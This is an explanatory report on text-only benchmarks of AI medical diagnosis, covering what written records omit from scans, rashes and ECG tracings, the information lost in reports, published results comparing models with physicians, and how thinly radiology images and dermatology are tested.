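# Text-only tests of AI diagnosis and what they miss without images and biosignals

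## What a written record keeps of a scan, a rash or a heart tracing

In text-only tests of medical AI, a model has to diagnose a patient from a written account, which may be an examination question, a published case or notes from a hospital's files. The account contains no scan, photograph of the skin or heart tracing, although doctors rely on all of these. At most, the model receives words or numbers that a person or a machine has already drawn from them. What a good score means therefore depends on how the original observations were turned into text.

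Most of the models tested are large language models (LLMs), which are trained to continue text and can answer questions and reason in words. A vision-language model (VLM) also accepts images, which it turns into numbers and processes together with the words. Researchers call a model or a test multimodal when it uses more than one kind of input. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases with known answers. Many medical benchmarks consist of vignettes, short case descriptions that a clinician has written or edited for teaching or exams. The usual task is to produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's presentation.

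Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, trace written-case tests to a 1959 paper in which Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed difficult written cases as the standard for judging diagnostic computers. More recent tests also draw on the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's or clinic's digital file on a patient, which includes notes, codes, laboratory values and written reports.

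### From the bedside to the record

A hypothetical 60-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with pain on the left side of his chest and a rash below the shoulder blade. A nurse types his complaint in one sentence and enters his pulse, temperature and blood pressure. A technician attaches electrodes and records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. A doctor questions him, listens to his chest and looks at the rash, then orders a chest X-ray and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

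The record preserves the blood test best, because the analyzer produces a single number and the record stores it. It loses a great deal of the rash, and how much depends on the doctor's description. "Rash on left chest" and "clustered blisters in a band on the left side, stopping at the midline" can both accurately describe the same rash. Only the longer description points to shingles, a viral infection of a nerve that can cause chest pain much like that of heart disease. Unless somebody photographs the rash, the doctor's description is the only record of it after the skin heals.

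Hospitals keep X-rays in full, but usually outside the electronic health record (EHR). *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a US government guide, lists radiology images among the typical contents of an EHR. But the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reports in its *Request for Information* (2026), a notice about the exchange of diagnostic images, that hospitals often store images outside the EHR, in picture archiving and communication systems (PACS) or similar archives. The notice counts photographs and video as diagnostic images. The guide and the notice can both be right, because a record may hold a link that opens the image in another program. US certification criteria for record software once included access to images, and such a link was enough to meet them. Regulators dropped that criterion in 2015, and in December 2025 HHS withdrew a newer proposal for image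 links. A researcher who exports only the text of a record for an AI test therefore gets the radiologist's report but not the image.

Some of the radiologist's measurements are also left out of the written record. According to *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a radiologist may measure a lesion in the image viewer without the system storing the result as structured data, and staff may copy values from a PET scan into the narrative by hand. HHS has also heard of staff typing image measurements into EHRs.

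The ECG is a biosignal, a continuous measurement of the body over time, as are brain-wave recordings and blood-pressure waveforms. A standard ECG has 12 leads, each of which measures the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. *MEETI* (2025) describes MIMIC-IV-ECG, a public archive of about 800,000 ECGs from a Boston hospital. Each recording lasts ten seconds and samples each lead 500 times a second, which makes 12 × 10 × 500 = 60,000 numbers. The independent evidence is somewhat less than that, partly because neighboring samples are very similar. Digital machines also compute the six limb leads from only two of them, as the *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* explains, so eight channels with 40,000 numbers contain all the information in the recording.

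Even so, the written version is short. *MS-ECG-FM* (Lewis, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured the length of the reports that accompany the same archive. It counted tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The ECG machine's own report has a median length of 17 tokens, a single line. The median is 33 for a cardiologist's report on the tracing, 108 for a chest X-ray report and 484 for a chest CT report. The discharge summary, which covers an entire hospital stay, has a median of 2,464.

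A short report leaves out relevant information from the tracing. Machine reports use a limited set of statements about rhythm, conduction and the shape of the wave, but Lewis and colleagues cite work in which researchers detected a weakly pumping heart, a narrowed aortic valve or a high potassium level from the waveform itself. Doctors do not routinely diagnose those conditions from an ECG, so the reports seldom include them.

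Bedside monitors produce far more data, and hospitals discard most of it. A single signal sampled 500 times a second produces 43 million data points a day. *Development and Implementation of the Portable Operating Room Tracker App* describes a children's hospital that discards its monitor data after two or three days and copies small samples into the record every five minutes to four hours. *Disentangling the clinical data chaos* reports that only a few hospitals keep a separate database of these signals. For *Use of a continuous single lead electrocardiogram analytic to predict patient deterioration*, University of Michigan researchers took vital signs from the EHR but had to get the ECG waveforms from such a database.

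Shah, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *EHR Sampling Interval Bias Detection and Burden of Blood Pressure Excursions*, measured how much such sampling misses. They studied 78 children on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The monitors recorded blood pressure every five seconds, for a total of 11.4 million values, while the EHR held 29,167, with a median gap of half an hour. The researchers found 13,936 three-minute windows in the monitor data in which pressure stayed below the 10th percentile for the child's age, and 3,471 in the EHR. These counts depend on the method, since a window with fewer readings meets the criterion more easily. The data also come from a single center.

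The EHR also left out readings unevenly. For the median child, pressure was high 2.2% of the time according to the monitor and 4.4% according to the EHR. Shah and colleagues suspect that staff chart more often during long spells of instability. If so, the EHR is a biased sample of the signal as well as a small one, and a model that reads it would overestimate one problem and miss most short episodes of the other.

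### Missing, described and reduced findings

The label "text-only" covers three different situations, and they do not all push the difficulty of a case in the same direction.

A written record may omit a finding. If nobody wrote down the rash, the model gets a description of a man with chest pain and a normal troponin but not the best clue, which makes the case harder than the one the doctor faced. The model also can't tell whether the skin was clear or nobody recorded what it looked like.

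A finding may instead arrive as an expert's description, which can make the case easier because the expert has already spotted it. The emergency cases used by Brodeur and colleagues are an example. At triage, the model received the nurse's note, the vital signs and a few basic facts. For the next stage, the researchers collected the emergency doctor's history, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and written reasoning. The physicians compared with the model worked from the same text, so the comparison was even, but neither side had to find anything on a scan.

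Expert wording often includes part of the answer. In one published case that Brodeur and colleagues reprint, a radiologist describes a whole-body scan, places the strongest signal in the head of the left thigh bone and adds that this is "the most likely site of tumor" in the suspected disease. This passage was in the answer key. If it had been in the question, it would have left little to work out. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the Brodeur paper, made a similar distinction in an interview with Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He said the models are "really good at integrating information that a physician curates" but poor at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining a patient in the room.

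An experiment on chest X-rays illustrates how much a written description can reveal. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, took 15,000 examinations with two images each and trained classifiers to detect five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Classifiers given only the two images scored 0.694. Those given the radiologist's report scored 0.979, and they stayed above 0.973 after the researchers deleted the names of the findings and their synonyms.

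That gap is wider than it would be in a fair comparison. A program had extracted the correct answers from those same reports, so the text classifier was partly recovering answers from the text they came from. The image classifier relied on a network trained on general photographs and never adapted to X-rays. The experiment is good evidence that report text leaks the answer, but it is a poor test of how well AI can read a chest X-ray. The stated reason for the examination, which a clinician writes before anyone has looked at the images, scored 0.749 by itself, so text can also carry information that is not in the image.

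In the remaining situation, a machine reading or a summary number replaces the signal. "Normal sinus rhythm" replaces 60,000 voltages, and a single blood pressure reading replaces half an hour of them. Whether this helps depends on the question. For the man with chest pain, a correct line stating that the ECG shows no sign of a heart attack means the model doesn't have to interpret a difficult tracing. But if the machine misread the tracing, or has no phrase for the relevant pattern, the model has no tracing to check the line against.

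The same case may omit the rash, describe the X-ray in words and report the ECG only in part. A single benchmark score therefore averages tasks that are harder than real practice with tasks that are easier.

### What an incomplete report costs an ideal reader

A small calculation shows the effect of omissions. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease with a visible sign. The sign appears in 90% of patients with the disease (90% sensitivity) and is absent in 90% of those without the disease (90% specificity). Suppose also that the person who writes the report never invents the sign but omits it, at random, for one in five patients who show it. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients.

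| What the reader knows | Patients | Of whom have the disease | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign seen directly | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| Sign looked for and not seen | 820 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Sign present in the report | 144 | 72 | 50% |
| Sign absent from the report | 856 | 28 | 3.3% |

A report that mentions the sign is just as informative as seeing the sign directly, but the other reports are less reassuring because they now cover 28 patients with the disease instead of 10.

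Information theory puts a single figure on the loss. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), in bits, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. The mutual information between an observation and the disease is the average amount by which the observation lowers that uncertainty:

- Before any observation: H(0.10) = 0.469 bits.
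- After a direct look: 0.18 × H(0.50) + 0.82 × H(0.012) = 0.258 bits, so the look supplies 0.21 bits.
- After reading the report: 0.144 × H(0.50) + 0.856 × H(0.033) = 0.322 bits, so the report supplies 0.15 bits.

Leaving out one sign in five has removed about 30% of the information. A benchmark could easily fail to detect this loss. A reader who diagnoses the disease whenever the sign is present makes 100 errors per 1,000 patients after a direct look (90 false alarms and 10 missed cases) and the same number from the report (72 and 28). Calling everyone healthy also produces 100 errors. The difference appears only when the two kinds of error have different weights. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted total is 90 + (10 × 10) = 190 with a direct look and 72 + (10 × 28) = 352 with the report.

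### The data processing inequality and its limits

The example is an instance of a general theorem, the data processing inequality. Let D be the disease, X the image and R a report written from the image. If R depends on D only through X, then

I(D; R) ≤ I(D; X),

where I stands for mutual information. No way of summarizing, cleaning or rewording the image can add information about the disease. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, give the counterpart for diagnosis. A perfect classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, never makes fewer errors on the processed data than on the original. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) states the rule in terms of decisions: adding noise to the evidence cannot lower the smallest expected cost available to a decision maker who is free to use any decision rule. The step from 190 to 352 follows that pattern. The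 two sides can also be equal. A report that reads "fracture of the left wrist" may preserve everything in the film that bears on whether the wrist is broken.

The condition about R is easy to overlook. Radiologists usually know why a colleague ordered the scan, and they may have older scans, so their reports can contain information about the patient that is not in the image. The theorem then limits the information in the report only to what was in all the radiologist's sources combined, and the report could be more informative than the image alone, even to a perfect reader.

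The theorem gives little guidance about actual models, which make imperfect use of their input. Turgeman and Tirer study a simple classifier that learns the average appearance of two classes from a limited number of examples. They prove that some form of processing improves its accuracy for any finite training set. The processing they construct reduces the data to fewer dimensions but preserves the difference between the classes, so less irrelevant variation gets into the estimates.

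Their formula gives an error rate of about 43%, little better than guessing, for a classifier with 10,000 raw measurements per case, ten training examples per class and well-separated classes (a signal-to-noise ratio of 4). Compressing the data to 100 well-chosen measurements lowers the error rate to about 10%. A perfect classifier errs 2.3% of the time both before and after compression, because the compression discards nothing that helps tell the classes apart. A good radiology report similarly discards most of the pixels but keeps much of what separates one disease from another, which greatly helps a model trained on few scans.

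*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds this dependence on the reader into its definition of information. Its measure counts only what a specified family of predictors can extract, so processing can create usable information. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message, which in the classical sense contains as much information as the original because unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. But the encrypted message is almost useless to a reader without the key until it is decrypted.

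An LLM that accepts only text can't extract anything from the pixels of an X-ray, but it can extract a good deal from one sentence by a radiologist. A vision-language model (VLM) can use both, though how much it gets from the pixels depends on its training and design. The data processing inequality implies that a report written from the film alone can't contain more information about the patient than the film does, but the report may still be the better input for a particular VLM.

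## How well models diagnose from text alone

Language models have outscored doctors in several tests in which both read the same written case. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 models with hundreds of physicians in five experiments on prepared cases and a sixth on real emergency patients. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the final version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in *Science* in April 2026. OpenAI has since replaced the o1 models, released in late 2024, with stronger ones, so the results probably understate what current models can do with text.

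### Published cases and vignettes

The hardest prepared cases were clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), in which an expert reasons through a puzzling case before colleagues reveal the confirmed diagnosis. o1-preview, an early release of o1, wrote a differential diagnosis for each of 143 cases, and two physicians graded the lists. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. In 97.9% of cases, the list included the correct diagnosis or a suggestion that was very close or helpful.

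One case in the preprint shows how much the choice of measure matters. The patient was infected with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium people catch from animals. The model ranked anthrax first and the correct infection third, and Brodeur and colleagues gave the list full marks. Full marks are reasonable if a doctor will work through the list, but much less so if a system acts on the first diagnosis.

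The model might have seen some of these cases in training. It scored 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But judging from the percentages, the later group had only 34 cases, too few to rule out a modest benefit from memorization.

Doctors find these cases hard too. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists results from an earlier study by McDuff and colleagues in which 20 internists worked on 302 of the conferences. Without AI, they included the correct diagnosis in their first ten suggestions 44.4% of the time. On 101 cases from that study, o1-preview did better than the physicians. Graders also judged its choice of the next test correct in 87.5% of 136 cases and unhelpful in 1.5%.

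The model also outscored physicians on five vignettes about managing patients, such as deciding what to do after a diagnosis. Its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians with conventional resources and 41% for physicians who could consult GPT-4, an older model. The physicians' scores came from an earlier trial. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd responding to the article, disputes that this gap shows the model is better than physicians. The gap calls for caution because a scoring sheet that gives points for each appropriate step can favor longer answers, and language models write at length.

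Results on the other prepared cases were mixed. On six diagnostic vignettes, o1-preview scored 97% and physicians with conventional resources scored 74%, but with so few cases the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On 20 teaching cases, the model earned a perfect score for documenting its reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians, but it was not significantly better at listing the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss.

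In a further experiment, the model estimated the probability of disease before and after a test result. In the four of five cases that the preprint tabulates, its estimates after a positive test ranged from accurate to badly wrong. For blocked heart arteries, the correct probability was between 2% and 11%. The model's median estimate was 10.9%, while clinicians estimated 70%. For a urinary tract infection, the correct probability was at most 8.3%, but the model estimated 90% and clinicians 80%. The model had been told the test result in both cases, so misreading the test can't explain its error on the urinary tract infection.

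### Seventy-six emergency patients

Editors of prepared cases usually remove irrelevant details and make sure the important ones are included. The emergency experiment instead used unedited records of patients picked at random from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers gave o1, GPT-4o and two senior internists the text available at three points in each patient's care, and asked for up to five possible diagnoses each time.

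The table combines the text listed in the preprint's methods with the final scores in *Science*, which cover 76 patients. Each score is the percentage of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| Point of care | Text collected | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, complaint, nurse's note, presumptive diagnosis, urgency, means of arrival, vital signs | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
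| Emergency physician's evaluation | History, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging reports, medical reasoning | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | Complaint, history, physical examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, while the two physicians diagnosed 42 and 38 correctly. By admission, o1 was correct for 62 patients and the better physician for 60. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two assessment points.

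The methods list no imaging reports at triage. These first appear with the emergency physician's evaluation, and a doctor's admission note may repeat their contents. The methods do not list an ECG at any stage, either as a tracing or as a machine's reading. The readers could have learned an ECG result from a doctor's note, but the model never had to interpret the tracing. Emergency staff usually perform an ECG within minutes when a patient arrives with chest pain.

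The later notes also contain other doctors' opinions. An admitting doctor's "assessment and plan" normally names the suspected disease, and the emergency physician's reasoning often does too, so a reader could score well at admission by repeating the treating team's leading diagnosis. This may partly explain why the gap between o1 and the better physician shrank from 12 percentage points to 3, although extra test results would also make the cases easier for everyone. The triage result is better evidence of independent diagnosis, even though the nurse's entry included a presumptive diagnosis.

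The experiment compared the readers fairly, since they all had the same text and the graders did not know who had written which list. When asked to guess who had, one grader answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. According to the preprint, however, the same two graders had also established each patient's final diagnosis from the full record. Grading also involved judgment, and they gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before resolving their differences.

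The experiment doesn't show how o1 would compare with a doctor at the bedside. The two internists never met the patients, so their scores of 55.3% and 50.0% at triage are not estimates of how often emergency doctors are right. A doctor in the room can see that a patient is gray and sweating, look under the shirt for a rash and ask another question. Brodeur and colleagues say that they tested both humans and models only on text, which left out information such as the patient's level of distress and medical images. They add that existing studies suggest models reason less well about such inputs.

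The choice of patients also limits the result. All of them were ill enough to be admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care, so the sample excludes people who were sent home or admitted directly for surgery. It also contains few of the problems that dermatologists see in clinics, which other tests built from hospital records tend to miss too.

Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release that described the model as outperforming doctors in "emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he points out that the task was to write a second opinion, with no real-time decisions and no patient to manage. In the interview with Narang, Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, similarly considers the study good evidence that the models' diagnostic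 skill extends from vignettes to real clinical data, but not that using them improves patient care.

### When the model has to order the tests

In all of these experiments, someone else had decided what to ask the patient and which tests to run. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft preprint, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) let the model make those decisions. They turned 304 NEJM conferences into interactive cases that each open with two or three sentences about the patient. The model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

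A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full published case and answers each request in words. If the first model orders a chest CT, it receives a description of the findings. The Gatekeeper's instructions forbid it to interpret results or hint at the diagnosis. Physicians checked 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis.

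Models and doctors often order tests that the published patient never had. At first the Gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, but players could then infer which requests departed from the patient's actual workup. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent plausible results that fit the rest of the case, so some imaging findings in the benchmark may describe scans that nobody took. Inventing results is easy in text, but a version with real images would need a convincing artificial scan for every unexpected imaging order.

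Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the final diagnoses on a five-point scale, and a score of four or more counted as correct. The researchers estimated the cost of each investigation from a US health system's price list, counting $300 for each physician visit.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general physicians, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
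| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with Microsoft's orchestrator, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with Microsoft's orchestrator, highest-accuracy setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The orchestrator is a set of instructions that makes one model play five doctors, including one who tracks the likeliest diseases, one who looks for contrary evidence and one who objects to wasteful tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the orchestrator, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With it, the model asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and solved the case for $795. Better reading of the scan would not have helped, because the diagnosis depended on asking what the patient had drunk.

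The physicians' 19.9% accuracy is a poor measure of how well doctors can diagnose. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care, and they faced cases that the journal had chosen for their difficulty. They weren't allowed to consult colleagues, search the internet or open a textbook, because the answers to the cases are online.

*Science* published a revised version of Microsoft's study in October 2026, with a fairer comparison that reduced the orchestrator's lead over physicians from about four to one to a little more than two to one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the orchestrator solved 83% of the complex cases, physicians with textbooks and online references solved 36%, and physicians without them solved 22%. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the orchestrator scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. Those cases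 come from a major database of emergency admissions, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, a Reuters story.

The emergency set partly answers the objection that the original test had no healthy patients and none with a trivial complaint. A model that always suspects a rare disease would do well on NEJM cases but badly in a clinic, and Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure false alarms. The comparison still leaves out specialists, even though a general physician would refer many of these patients to one.

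### Simulated care from hospital records

Only two years earlier, language models had done worse than physicians on a similar test. Hager and colleagues (2024) built simulated cases from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from the same Boston hospital, and had the models gather information and diagnose patients with acute abdominal disease.

Ferber and colleagues returned to MIMIC-IV with newer models in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026). Their system, MIRA, works inside a simulated EHR. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, MIRA takes the patient's history, orders laboratory work and imaging, and writes a treatment plan, choosing from more than 85,000 options. A second AI agent plays the patient. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that on 311 cases that ten physicians also attempted, MIRA was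 right 87.8% of the time and the physicians 78.1%. MIRA also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the physicians.

The models have clearly improved, but the two studies used different cases and gave the models different tools, so their results don't show by how much. One weakness of MIRA is that its simulated patient's answers come from the discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of the stay, usually knowing the diagnosis. The summary therefore tends to keep the symptoms that turned out to matter, while a real patient in an emergency department mentions many irrelevant symptoms and may forget an important one. The test also covers only eight diagnoses, far fewer than an emergency doctor has to consider.

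### The case for testing in text

The best argument for text-only tests is that they match a job hospitals could give to software now. Notes, laboratory values and reports are already in the electronic health record (EHR), while scans are often in separate archives. A program that offers a second opinion after the radiologist has reported will have that report in practice, so it makes sense to include it in the test. Newer benchmarks such as PhysicianBench take this approach further. PhysicianBench sets 100 long tasks in a simulated EHR, based on primary care doctors' real requests for specialist advice, and checks whether the model retrieves the right data and takes the right actions.

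Text-only tests are also cheaper to run. In the emergency experiment, two physicians had to grade 911 lists by hand. Microsoft's automated judge can grade any number, and it agreed well with physicians on a sample of 112 diagnoses. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. Running the diagnostic model cost about 15 cents a case, which let Nori and colleagues compare more than a dozen models. However, much of this saving comes from having the answer in words, and an automated judge could grade a written diagnosis just as cheaply if the model had looked at the scan itself. Using text as the input saves the work of obtaining images, anonymizing them and getting permission to share them.

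Text-only tests also help separate errors of reasoning from errors of perception. If a model is given the correct findings and still reaches the wrong diagnosis, as in the urinary infection example, it has not misread a scan. Text-only benchmarks can look for such failures directly. SCT-Bench tests how models change a judgment when given new and sometimes conflicting information, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* warns that models with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions may do poorly on it. NOHARM uses real requests for specialist advice. Across 31 models, recommendations with the potential for severe harm occurred in up to 22.2% of cases.

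A text-only score partly reflects the perception of whoever described the findings. In one NEJM case that Brodeur and colleagues reprint, the published description of a bowel CT scan reports thickening along at least 20 cm of the small intestine and a "comb sign", in which swollen blood vessels beside the bowel look like the teeth of a comb. It adds that the sign reflects inflammation. Anyone given that description can look up which diseases cause the sign, without having to find the vessels among hundreds of scan images and recognize that they are abnormal.

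A simple formula shows why this could change who wins. Let *q* be the probability that a reader interprets the scan correctly, *a* the reader's diagnostic accuracy after a correct interpretation, and *b* the accuracy after a wrong one. Overall accuracy is then

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

A text-only test with a correct report measures only *a*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 82% from correct reports and a physician 75%, and that each falls to 30% after a misreading. If the model reads 70% of scans correctly and the physician 90%, then

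- the model's overall accuracy is 0.70 × 0.82 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 66%;
- the physician's is 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 71%.

The model wins on text but loses on the full task. It would win both if its reading were equally good, so a text score can't show which would win the full task without a separate measurement of *q*. CPC-Bench, a newer benchmark based on the NEJM conferences, adds image questions partly for this reason.

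Even the formula assumes that looking comes before reasoning. In practice, a doctor may see shingles blisters only after suspecting shingles and lifting the patient's shirt to check. Microsoft's test captures part of this, because the model must choose an examination before it receives the result. In a fixed case, the treating doctor has already decided where to look, and both the model and the physicians compared with it benefit from that decision.

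## Why radiology and dermatology are thinly covered by tests built from records

A test built from written records should work worst for specialties that diagnose mainly by looking, such as radiology and dermatology. In line with this, published counts show that researchers have run few tests of language models in dermatology. They have tested the models on radiology more often than on most specialties, but usually with a report, a request form or a quiz question instead of a scan.

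### What the audits count

*Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% of them used data from real patient care. More studies tested medical knowledge (44.5%), for example with licensing-exam questions, than diagnosis (19.5%).

Bedi and colleagues assigned 25.6% of the studies to no particular specialty, 16.4% to internal medicine, 11.4% to surgery and 6.9% to ophthalmology. Nuclear medicine, physical medicine and medical genetics each had less than 1%. Radiology and dermatology appear in neither group, so their shares presumably lie in between. The review excluded studies of multimodal tasks, so it can't show how rare tests with images are.

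In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks on 46 criteria, from 0 (not met) to 2 (fully met). A language model proposed the scores, and three researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them, using only public documents. The team judged 37 of the 56 benchmarks (66%) insufficiently diverse or representative. They attribute much of the gap between the benchmarks and clinical practice to convenience, since exam questions are easier to obtain than clinical data.

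The 66% figure doesn't measure whether benchmarks neglect certain specialties. The relevant criteria are whether the data represent the target population and whether the developers set and checked goals for diversity. A benchmark devoted entirely to chest X-rays could meet both.

Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) give figures for both specialties in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*. They searched five databases in January 2025 and, from 25,156 records, kept 247 studies that tested at least one LLM in health care and reported a numerical result. They sorted the studies into 19 specialties, and a study could belong to more than one. Radiology came third, behind internal medicine (57 studies) and surgery (40). Dermatology was near the bottom, level with pathology, which also depends on images.

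Two narrower reviews can help check that ranking. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* covers only studies of diagnosis. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* covers studies in which people graded the models' answers.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on tests built from records. It has 25 scenarios, each a question that a clinician might ask when auditing a patient's file, and applies each one to 30 patients. Four scenarios are about general hospital operations. The other 21 each have a single primary specialty and together cover 14 specialties.

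| Audit or benchmark | What it counts | Radiology | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuoka and colleagues | 247 evaluations of LLMs in health care | 35 (14.2%) | 6 (2.4%) |
| *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* | 83 studies of diagnosis | 16 (19.3%) | 4 (4.8%) |
| *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* | Articles in which people graded the answers | 12, the most of any specialty | Fewer than 5 |
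| Chatrath and colleagues | 25 scenarios based on hospital records | Included | None |

The count by Matsuoka and colleagues contradicts the claim that tests underrepresent radiology. Its 19 specialty totals add up to 305, counting some studies more than once, so an even split would give each specialty about 16 studies. Radiology has more than twice that many, and dermatology has well under half. An even split is an arbitrary benchmark because some specialties see far more patients than others, but radiology would still look well covered under quite different benchmarks.

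Dermatology's figure is less reliable. An LLM assigned the specialties, and no person checked them against the papers. The researchers only compared the LLM's safety categories with the kind of metric each study reported. If the LLM misfiled three dermatology studies under other specialties, the true total would be 50% higher, while the same error would hardly change radiology's share. Dermatology also ranks low in *Large Language Model Architectures in Health Care*, a scoping review in which it accounts for three of 114 studies (2.6%).

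Ophthalmologists also diagnose largely from images, yet ophthalmology came fourth in the count by Matsuoka and colleagues, with 24 studies. Radiology also had many tests, but dermatology and pathology had few, so something besides the need for images must explain the difference.

### Many radiology studies, fewer scans

Al Zaabi, Alshibli and colleagues (2025), in *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology*, recorded what kind of data each study used. They reviewed 67 peer-reviewed studies published from 2022 to 2024:

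- 43 (64%) used text, such as radiology reports, request forms or quizzes;
- 10 (15%) used images;
- 12 (18%) used multimodal data;
- 2 (3%) used exam questions or data from a radiology department's information system.

At most 22 of the 67 studies, about a third, gave a model images, which is a low share for a specialty whose main work is reading images.

The 64% share partly reflects the tasks researchers chose. Ten of the studies extracted information from reports, and others drafted reports, simplified them for patients or picked a suitable scan from a doctor's request. A model doesn't need the scan to simplify a report. Al Zaabi and colleagues list 11 studies under diagnosis from images and five under diagnosis from clinical cases, so images were more common when the model had to make a diagnosis. Because the 64% covers uses of language models across radiology, it overstates how often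 researchers tested diagnosis from text.

The review also stops at the end of 2024. Leading language models now routinely accept images, so the share of image studies has probably risen since. The review includes only systems with a language component, so its counts exclude the image classifiers that developers had built for radiology long before 2024, for tasks such as finding a nodule in the lung.

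There are now so many studies of language models in radiology that it is easy to miss whether a model read the scans or only descriptions of them. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* covers 246 LLM studies in radiology alone, almost as many as Matsuoka and colleagues found for all of health care under their own criteria. The most common subject, in 109 studies, was performance on radiology cases, but a "radiology case" may or may not include an image. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy* combines 28 studies with 8,852 cases, and it counts a case whether the model received the image or a text description.

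The total therefore mixes cases where the model had to find the abnormality with cases where someone had already found and described it, as with the "comb sign" on the bowel CT.

Some tests involve a scan but hardly depend on what it shows. One scenario in CliniCARE-Bench asks whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The model looks up creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and compares the values after the scan with an earlier baseline. A rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline, counts as acute kidney injury. If the baseline is 0.8 mg/dL, the threshold is 1.1, since 1.5 times the baseline would be 1.2.

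The scenario uses the CT scan only as the starting point for measuring time. The model has to distinguish when the scan was done from when a doctor ordered it, and the radiology report can help confirm the scan time. The answer is the same whether the scan showed a tumor, a blood clot or nothing at all. Auditors need to answer questions like this one, and the scenario tests useful skills, but a good score isn't evidence that a model can interpret CT scans.

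Ophthalmology has a similar problem. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *LMOD+* that recent ophthalmology benchmarks for language models have mostly used text, such as multiple-choice questions about eye disease. An ophthalmologist combines a patient's history with photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, but a text question omits the visual patterns that show diabetic eye disease getting worse.

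Qin and colleagues responded with a benchmark of 32,633 images, covering 12 common conditions and five types of image. They built it with a process for turning existing or new image collections into tests for vision-language models. This was possible because ophthalmologists already store many images in standard formats. Radiologists do too, so both fields have a way to fill the gap. Dermatologists have collections of lesion photographs, but general hospital records seldom include photographs of ordinary rashes.

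### Dermatology in a test of everyday questions

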